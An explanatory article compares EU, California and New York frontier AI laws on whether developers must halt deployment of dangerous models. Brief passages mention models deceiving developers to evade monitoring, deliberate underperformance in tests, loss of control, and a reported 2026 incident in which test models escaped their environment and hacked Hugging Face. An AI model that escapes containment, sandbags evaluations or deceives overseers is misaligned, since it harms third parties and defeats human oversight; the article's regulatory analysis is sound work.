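# Do Frontier AI Laws Ever Require a Developer to Halt Deployment?

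## How to tell a duty to halt from a duty to disclose

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union has had such rules since August 2025 and California since January 2026, and New York's start on January 1, 2027. All of them address the risk that a model contributes to very large-scale harm, but they differ a lot in what a company must do when it finds that risk in its own model. Some require the company to hold the model back, while others let it release the model as long as it publishes what it found. American states have mostly chosen to require publication. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

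### Frontier models and deployment

Legislators define a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, because a law needs a more precise definition than the ordinary sense of a model near the top at the moment. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) copies this definition into New York law.

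The EU's term is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", where systemic risk means large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies under the EU AI Act if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, have them. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities. Companies may contest the presumption by showing that their model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

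Both state laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside lab mainly for testing doesn't count, and neither does use by the company's own staff. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without deploying it. This matters because, even before release, a thief could copy the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), or the model could get around its developer's oversight while doing internal work. SB 53 requires the biggest developers to address both risks.

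A company might find its own model too dangerous to release mostly because nobody writes a model's abilities in by hand. Engineers train the model on large amounts of data and then test it to find out what it can do, and the tests can reveal abilities that no one was aiming for. SB 53's term for the worst of these dangers is "catastrophic risk," which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

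The developer can try to fix the problem, for instance by training the model to refuse or by filtering its inputs and outputs. Sometimes the fix won't hold. The company then has an expensive model, competitors close behind, and evidence, though probably not certainty, that release could get people killed. Because of this uncertainty, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a rulebook that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a safety margin. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the Code, lists doubts the margin should cover, such as tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability and safeguards that users circumvent.

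### Three kinds of rule

A law can respond to that situation in three ways.

- A duty to halt is a legal rule under which a developer must not release a model, or must withdraw it, because of the risk it poses. Example: under Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, signatories (the companies that have signed it) proceed only if they determine that the model's systemic risks are acceptable.
- A procedural condition is a document or step that the developer must complete before release, however dangerous or harmless the model is. Example: New York's amended RAISE Act forbids a large developer to deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the state.
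- A disclosure duty is a legal rule that a developer must publish or report something, whatever it then decides to do with the model. Example: SB 53 requires a transparency report on each new frontier model, at the latest when the developer deploys it.

The wording of a clause is a poor guide to whether it imposes a duty to halt or a duty to disclose. New York's filing rule reads like a ban, since no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a statement. But the statute requires the statement to cover only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and nothing about what the model can do.

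A better test is to imagine that a company has two models, one harmless and one that can talk an amateur through making a nerve agent, and that it does its paperwork honestly for both. If a rule allows the company to deploy both, it isn't a duty to halt. New York's filing rule allows both. So does California's transparency report requirement, although a large developer would have to disclose the nerve agent model's risks, because the report must summarize its risk assessments and their results. Under the EU Code, the company can't deploy the dangerous model unless it judges the risk acceptable.

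Disclosure can still change what a company does, though the company still decides whether to release the model. A developer that must publish a bad test result may decide not to release, and it can't simply hide the result, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The California legislature was fairly open about the limits of disclosure. It said it intended to create more transparency, and added that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

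The same distinction applies after a model is released. California and New York require developers to report certain incidents, but these reporting clauses don't require them to take the model offline. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and someone dies, it has 15 days to report the incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

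### Four questions to put to each law

Sorting the clauses isn't quite enough, because a developer can end up having to stop under a law that contains no duty to halt, and can sometimes ignore one cheaply under a law that does. Four questions cover the ground:

1. Does the text forbid release above some level of risk, and who sets and judges that level?
2. Has the developer bound itself to stop?
3. Can an official or a court order a stop?
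4. What does going ahead cost?

The second half of question 1 matters as much as the first, because a ban on unacceptable risk is much weaker if the company that wants to release the model also decides what is acceptable. Letting an outsider check the company's reasoning makes the ban stronger. Signatories of the EU Code define their own risk levels, but they must justify them in documents sent to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. New York's legislature originally barred deployment at an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm. A court could have interpreted "unreasonable" for itself, but amendments removed the ban before it took effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

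Question 2 arises because the biggest developers have written policies, known as frameworks, on how they assess severe risks and what they do about them. Both state laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain risk threshold, the duty to comply makes it illegal to break that promise. Without such a promise, there is nothing to enforce. Neither state prescribes the content of the thresholds, and Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* adds that neither law explicitly mandates any specific test. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

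On question 3, the EU and the two states differ sharply. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling a model, began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SB 53 provides for injunctions only in whistleblower cases. For New York, Gluck lists injunctive relief among the attorney general's options, but the violations section of Senate Bill 8828 provides only for money penalties, and the bill's text is the better authority. Both statutes preserve remedies under other laws, so the question is not fully settled in either state.

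California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the state can also penalize a developer $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. Both states define a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is at most about 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the transparency report, but the penalty clauses for a missing report name only large developers.

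### Who the laws cover, and since when

| | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations); the Code covers signatories only | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the main duties need revenue above $500 million as well | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
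| Release | Yes | Yes: transparency report | Yes: transparency report and filing |
| Internal use | Yes, under the Code | Yes: framework, and regular risk summaries to the state | Yes: framework, risk summaries and filing |
| Development | Yes, under the Code | Only as far as the framework deals with it | Filing, and whatever the framework adds |

The New York column describes a law that does not apply until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would later pass agreed changes, a New York practice known as a chapter amendment. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Large developers must register by the day the act begins to apply. Registration had opened by mid-November 2026, when Attorney General Letitia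 James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The EU column combines the AI Act, which binds every provider it covers, with the Code, which is voluntary. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the main reason to sign the Code is that regulators presume a company that follows it complies with the Act, while other companies have to prove compliance some other way. The difference between the Act and the Code matters most for models that are never released. Signatories accept limits on development and use as well as on release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page quotes, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that hasn't signed could therefore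 argue that the Commission has no authority over a model it uses only for research. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The compute thresholds are becoming outdated in opposite ways. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to some 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier. The American threshold, by contrast, may be too high. Compute used to track capability well, but Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how the link has weakened as developers get more from methods such as distillation (training one model on another's output) and reasoning training.

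On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In a forum post the next day, backslashN pointed out that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train, including the later stages of training (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter replied that the most powerful Claude models may still be above that threshold, which California and New York use to define a "frontier model". But if the figure is right, many leading models fall outside the definition in both states. Their developer would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but it could release the others without a transparency report. This is less of a problem in the EU, where the threshold is lower and the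 Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the state's definition.

### Where risk thresholds came from

Companies set risk thresholds before any legislature required them. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments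 were voluntary, and no one could enforce them. By 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had risk policies, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares with the EU Code. Lawmakers then built on these policies. The California legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, treats the frameworks that the Code requires as the companies' existing policies under a new name. The laws also let companies continue to set their own thresholds, which is why question 1 has to include who sets the level.

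## The EU Code's rule against proceeding when risk is unacceptable

The European Commission published the final version of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, addresses whether a company may release a model. Independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald wrote that chapter, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on the drafts.

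The chapter has ten commitments, each with more detailed "measures" under it. Measure 4.2 forbids a company to proceed with a model whose risks aren't acceptable. The rule makes little sense without the steps before it, in which the company works out what "acceptable" means.

### Identifying and analyzing the risks

According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter, a signatory must first approve its framework, at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. It must then complete a full risk assessment at least once before release. It also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points it sets in advance (after a certain amount of training compute, for example), and may have to do the full assessment early if a result is worrying.

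The full assessment begins with a list of risks. Four of them are compulsory for every model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

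The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A risk is systemic only if it also has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

The drafters and stakeholders argued a good deal about this list. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes tension over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to others, such as violations of fundamental rights. It calls the result a compromise and observes that the four compulsory risks are mostly traditional AI safety concerns. The choice affects when a company has to stop, because it sets limits only for the risks it has identified. A model that discriminates against millions of job applicants would come under Measure 4.2 only if its developer had first identified discrimination as a systemic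 risk of that model.

Next, the company analyzes each risk. It gathers background information, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The tests must be at least state of the art. Testers must be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and they must try to keep the model from deliberately underperforming. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

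Independent outsiders must also test the model unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the company searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, the company must count the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which should make release somewhat harder to justify.

The risk estimate can be imprecise. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists quantitative risk indicators among the Code's requirements, but Measure 3.4 also accepts purely qualitative estimates, such as a score of "moderate". An outsider would have difficulty showing that a risk described this way exceeds the acceptable level.

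### Setting the limit

Under Measure 4.1, the company defines risk tiers for each of the four compulsory risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and they must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. A company might define a cyber tier as the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

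A company can still proceed with a model that has reached a high tier if safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Its framework must describe, in general terms, the safeguards that each tier calls for. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide what is acceptable, and justify why this method keeps the risks acceptable. It applies the test to each risk and to the overall systemic risk, so in principle a model could pass on each risk separately but fail on the overall risk.

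The company must then apply the safety margin. In practice, it should treat a model slightly under the limit as if it were over it. The margin should allow for weak tests and safeguards, improvements in the model after the test, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't specify how large it should be.

The company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. These estimates give the AI Office some warning and make it harder for the company to claim that a dangerous capability took it by surprise.

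### The decision to proceed or not

Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". The measure makes no exception for a company whose competitors have already released something similar. A company could try to write one into its acceptance criteria, but it would have to justify the exception there.

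If the risks aren't acceptable, or the company can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it has to fix this before it proceeds. The measure lists three things in particular that it will do:

1. keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary"
2. add safety or security mitigations
3. identify, analyze and judge the risks all over again

The words "as necessary" leave the company some choice. It might decide that a stricter license or a ban on certain uses is enough, and keep selling the model. But under the first sentence of the measure, the remaining risk must still be acceptable, whatever restriction the company picks. Under the chapter's recitals, signatories are also to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company would therefore have difficulty defending a token restriction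 just because the text allows restrictions.

The rule therefore sets no limit on how long a pause can last. A company may repeat the cycle as often as it likes, but if nothing makes the risk acceptable, it cannot proceed with the model. CSET also reads the rule as a process that the company repeats until every identified risk is acceptable.

The rule also covers models that are already on the market. The AI Act defines "placing on the market" as the first time a company makes a model available, but Measure 4.2 uses the broader term "making available". It also includes withdrawal and recall, which would make little sense in a rule that applied only to launches. After release, the company must keep monitoring the model and repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its original justification no longer holds, for example because of a serious incident, a near miss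 or a material change in the model's abilities. The new assessment can end in withdrawal. The Code is vague about how fast this has to happen, and says the company should update its report to the AI Office "within a reasonable amount of time". But if the company wants to release a modified version, it must finish the new assessment first.

Withdrawal works much better when a company runs its model on its own servers and can switch off access. If it has published the model's weights for anyone to download, it can take down the file but can't get the copies back. For open models, Measure 4.2 therefore has nearly all its practical effect on the decision whether to release. The Code suggests, among other safeguards, holding back the weights at first and giving access in stages.

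### Development and internal use

Measure 4.2 applies to development and use as well as release, and the glossary defines use as use "by the Signatory or other actors". On its face, a company that finds an unacceptable loss-of-control risk during training must address the risk before continuing, and can't have its own engineers use the model instead of selling it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example framework based on the Code. In it, development, release and use each go ahead only when the company considers the corresponding risk acceptable.

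Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, disagrees about internal use. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Papadatos argues that the AI Act regulates only models on the EU market, so the Code doesn't cover models that a company trains and uses purely for its own research. He calls this a crucial gap, because internal models are a major source of loss-of-control risk.

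The text supports both readings. The Code covers only general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and where the AI Act defines a term, the Act's definition prevails. A signatory could therefore rely on the Act's exclusion for research and development, as a company that hasn't signed could, and argue that a model it never means to sell isn't a "model" under the Code. But Article 55 of the Act expressly covers risks that stem from development, and that reference to development would have little effect if the exclusion covered everything before release.

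The best way to reconcile the two is probably to treat a model intended for the market as covered throughout its development, including while staff use it internally. Papadatos may well be right about a model that the company will never sell, but the Commission or a court would have to settle the point.

It's also unclear what it means not to "proceed" with development. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is development, and also one of the mitigations the Code recommends. The rule can't sensibly forbid the work that would make the model safe. The rule more likely means that the company shouldn't make the model more capable in the meantime, but the Code doesn't make that distinction.

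### The justification that goes to the AI Office

When a signatory decides to release a model, it has to explain itself. It does this in a Model Report, a document about one particular model, while the framework covers the company's general approach. Measure 7.2 requires three things in the report:

- a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
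- the conditions under which that justification would stop being valid
- an account of how the company made the decision, and whether outside evaluators or other external actors influenced it

The second item is perhaps the most useful for enforcement, because it commits the company in advance to the conditions that would change its conclusion. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report and reassess the model.

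Other measures require the company to support its justification with evidence. The report must include all test results relevant to the systemic risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. The AI Office can ask for more samples. For its most capable models, a company must generally send an updated report every six months.

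But the AI Office doesn't have to approve anything. The company must provide the report by the time it puts the model on the market, so it could send the report and launch the model on the same day. It may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the company's justification for considering the model safe, but not the detailed results, so the AI Office might lack most of the evidence for up to three weeks.

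The Code also requires a Model Report only for models that go on the market. If a company shelves a model as too dangerous, the Code doesn't require a report on that decision or on any continued internal use. The company must keep a record of key decisions in its risk assessments. The AI Office can request that record, but it would first have to know that there was something to ask about.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. The Code requires published summaries of frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, although AI Frontiers presents them as a firm requirement. CSET criticizes this condition because it limits outside scrutiny. The AI Office is therefore often the only outsider that can check whether a company's reasons for going ahead are sound.

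### Who decides what is acceptable

Measure 4.2 requires a company to halt if it finds the risk unacceptable, but the company decides what counts as unacceptable. According to Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, providers judge acceptability by their own criteria, which they set in advance. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore reach opposite decisions and both comply with the Code.

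Papadatos would like regulators to set the limits eventually, as they do in other high-risk industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one per 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Papadatos concedes that setting such numbers for every AI risk would be difficult now, because the science of measuring those risks is so young. This seems right, since a regulator can't do much with a numerical limit on the probability of an AI-assisted bioweapon attack if it has no way to measure that probability. But the same uncertainty makes a company's own judgment less trustworthy, particularly when it has a lot of money at stake.

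CSET argues that setting the criteria in advance deals with much of the problem, because a company then can't adjust its tolerance for risk just before a release. It also points out that most leading companies had not defined acceptable risk, so requiring them to write down a limit is an improvement.

The first argument is a little too generous, because companies may update their frameworks. An update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why, and the company has to send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The Code sets a two-week gap between approving the framework and releasing the model, but this appears only in the measure on creating a framework, not in the one on updating it. A company could try to relax its criteria a day or two before launch, and the AI Office might receive the explanation after the model was out. Having set the criteria in advance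 would make relaxing them embarrassing, and the AI Office could well object that the new criteria weren't properly justified, but the company could still make the change.

Measure 4.1 also limits the company's freedom. A determination counts only if the company takes the test results into account, applies a safety margin and uses criteria it can defend. A company whose tests showed that a model gave real help with a nerve agent would break the Code if it called the risk acceptable without explaining why, even though the decision was formally its own.

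A company can satisfy Measure 8.1 by, among other things, putting a senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development in charge of supporting and monitoring risk management. Neither this executive nor any government or outside evaluator gets a veto. The company has to describe whether outsiders influence its decisions, but it can answer that they don't.

Much then depends on the word "appropriate", which applies to the tiers, the margin and the mitigations. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* (2025) counted 107 uses of it in the safety section of the third draft and asked who would decide what it meant. The final glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. That gives the AI Office a standard to hold companies to, but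 not a very precise one. *Global AI Governance Overview* also criticizes the Code for giving companies too little guidance on how to turn tiers and thresholds into a working risk management system.

The chairs expected the AI Office to fill in some of this. In a statement released with the final text, they called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but also mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They wanted the AI Office to issue ongoing guidance on compliance and the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. They also supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. The rule will be worth little without enough officials who can understand the long technical justifications they have to examine.

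### How the rule changed during drafting

The drafters gradually made the rule firmer but dropped some provisions that would have made companies' limits easier to compare.

The second draft, published on December 19, 2024, only indirectly required signatories to stop. They would have promised to set out in their frameworks the conditions under which they wouldn't proceed with development or deployment, along with a process for taking a model out of service unless they had released it openly. They would also have promised to implement their frameworks, which would have bound them to their own conditions.

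The third draft followed on March 11, 2025. Under Commitment II.5 in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories would compare a model's risks with their acceptance criteria and use the comparison "to inform the decision" whether to proceed. This is a weak constraint, since a company could consider a bad result and proceed anyway. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the detailed measures would also have required providers to document fallback procedures for suspending development or deployment if risks remained unresolved. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, welcomed the draft's measure on acceptance criteria in its comment *EU AI Act* because the measure would make release decisions more transparent.

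In the final version, signatories commit to making the decision "based on" their determination of risk, and Measure 4.2 adds that they will proceed only if the risks are acceptable. The commitment now covers the outcome of the decision, whereas the earlier wording only committed them to having a procedure. The final text also extends the rule to risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, and drops the second draft's exception for openly released models.

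The second draft was stricter about the limits themselves. For each identified risk, companies had to define a tier that they explicitly labeled unacceptable, at least without safeguards. Where possible, they were to define their tiers on a fixed scale that allowed comparison between companies, and to follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. The final Measure 4.1 omits these requirements. It requires a tier that the model hasn't reached and an explanation of how the company uses its tiers, and only a general recital covers AI Office guidance. A common scale would have made it obvious if one company was accepting far more risk than the others.

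The second draft also proposed performance indicators. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a provider had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%. The third draft removed the indicators and gave providers more flexibility in how they met the Code's safety aims, according to the legal information service Lexis+ (2025).

The list of risks that companies must assess also shrank. The second draft's list included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the final Code mentions discrimination only as an example of what companies should consider. CDT, a digital rights organization, had objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) when the third draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional, arguing that existing EU law didn't cover the dangers that general-purpose models pose to those rights.

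The first draft would have required the Model Report to match what the company used internally to make its decision. Some respondents objected that this was onerous, and that legal departments might start requiring strict approval before staff could research risks. The chairs dropped the requirement and asked for the reasoning behind the decision instead. The worry about research was sensible, since a rule that discourages companies from looking for dangers would defeat its own purpose. But the AI Office may now receive an argument written for it rather than the memo the executives used to decide.

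### Article 55 and the companies that haven't signed

The binding law behind the voluntary Code is Article 55 of the AI Act. As the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page sets out, every provider of a model with systemic risk must do four things:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from its development, release or use
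- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus law, but the wording of these duties did not change in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* page reproduces.

Article 55 doesn't forbid a provider to release a dangerous model, and it doesn't mention acceptable risk. But if a provider has to mitigate a risk and can do so only by keeping the model off the market, then it arguably has a duty to do that. The article doesn't specify how far a provider must reduce a risk, however, so the provider could reply that it had mitigated the risk somewhat and that the law requires no more. Measure 4.2 closes this gap for signatories by requiring them to keep mitigating the risk until it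 is acceptable.

Signing the Code gives a company less legal protection than some sources claim. Article 55 of the Act gives a "presumption of conformity" to companies that comply with a harmonized standard, a formal technical standard that the Commission requests from European standards bodies. Until such a standard exists, providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, which is a weaker benefit. CSET, AI Frontiers and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) all credit signatories with the presumption, but the Act's text doesn't support this. The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following it isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The law firm DAC Beachcroft also notes that the Code gives no presumption. It says signatories get a simpler way to show compliance, and enforcement that focuses on whether they follow the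 Code.

The lack of a true presumption of conformity makes the rule against proceeding stronger in one way. The AI Office can accept that a signatory followed its own procedure and still conclude that it didn't adequately mitigate the risk under Article 55. If there were such a presumption, a signatory could set lax criteria, meet them and be fairly safe.

The reverse case, in which a signatory releases a model after judging its risks unacceptable, is less clear-cut. The signatory has broken a voluntary commitment, but the Commission's powers to order a recall or impose a fine come from the Act, so the Commission would still have to tie the release to a breach of the Act. That shouldn't be difficult, because the company's own documents would show that it had judged the risk unacceptable. Gil Gasiola describes an informal one-year grace period, now over for the original signatories, in which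 the AI Office would treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith and work with them toward full compliance.

Most leading Western developers signed up to the Code. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to it by July 30, 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, but Meta refused. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which includes Measure 4.2, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

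A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, is still subject to Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses, and it can expect more requests for information than a signatory gets. It doesn't have to promise to stop at unacceptable risk. It could propose, for example, to reduce risks as far as it considers practical and then release the model. CSET expects the Code to indicate the depth and rigor that regulators will look for, which would make such a proposal hard to defend, but the Act doesn't rule it out.

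Under Article 56, the Commission can give a code "general validity" throughout the EU through an implementing act. The AI Act doesn't specify what this would mean for companies that haven't signed the code. On one reading, they could no longer show compliance with Article 55 by alternative means, and would have to do so by meeting the Code's standards, including the rule against proceeding.

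## California's SB 53: disclosure, and a duty to keep one's own promises

California's law contains nothing like Measure 4.2. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill called SB 1047. After the veto, a group of experts he had convened made policy recommendations, which SB 53 tries to put into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

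SB 53 comes closest to imposing a duty to halt by requiring a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework. Whether the law ever requires a halt therefore depends on what the developer has promised and how easily it can withdraw that promise.

### What a large developer must do

Under the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer has four main duties:

- write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year
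- publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets
- report critical safety incidents to the same office

The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of internal use. The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. According to the committee's summary, the bill prescribes no particular standards and simply has developers explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

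All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must publish the basic part of the transparency report, which covers items such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the document developers already tend to publish with a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

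The act exempts the summaries about internal use from California's public records law, so the public never sees them. The Office of Emergency Services can read them, but the act gives it no power to object to their contents.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: access to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth occurs when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Earlier versions of the bill were broader. The committee says legislators limited some categories to incidents with actual harm, among other changes, to satisfy opponents.

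In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The breakout didn't trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on reporting by Politico. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway. It had opposed SB 53 before the law passed, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise confidential information.

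### No level of risk makes release illegal

A developer can fulfill all four duties and still release a model that it considers catastrophically dangerous. The act defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The legislature could have attached a ban to this term, but used it only for things that developers must assess, describe or report. The act prohibits developers outright only from making misleading statements and from silencing or punishing employees who report dangers.

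The transparency report doesn't delay a release either. The law sets no waiting period, and no official has to read the report first. A company could publish a summary of an alarming test result and release the model to customers at the same time.

The same is true after release. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 does not require a company to mitigate a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a deployed system. This is correct about the statute's own rules, though a company's framework might add such a duty.

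Courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, but a liberal reading would more naturally widen what companies have to disclose than create a ban on deployment that the legislature left out. The legislature's stated purpose was more transparency, and its remark about developers taking due care is in a statement of intent, which imposes no duty on anyone.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

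The same sentence of SB 53 that requires a developer to publish a frontier AI framework also requires the developer to comply with it. A separate clause makes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" liable for a civil penalty that depends on the severity of the violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to deploy a model that gives a novice real help with a nerve agent until outside experts have tried and failed to get around the model's safeguards. Tests show that a new model gives such help, and the experts get past its safeguards. If the company deploys the model anyway, it violates its framework and therefore California law. In effect, SB 53 requires this company to halt deployment until the safeguards hold or it changes its framework.

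But the act doesn't require a company to make such a promise. One of the ten subjects a framework must cover is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". The framework must therefore describe a review, but it needn't commit the company to any particular decision if the review goes badly. A company could write that a committee of executives will read the test results and use its judgment. It would then be following its framework even if the committee judged the model dangerous and launched it anyway.

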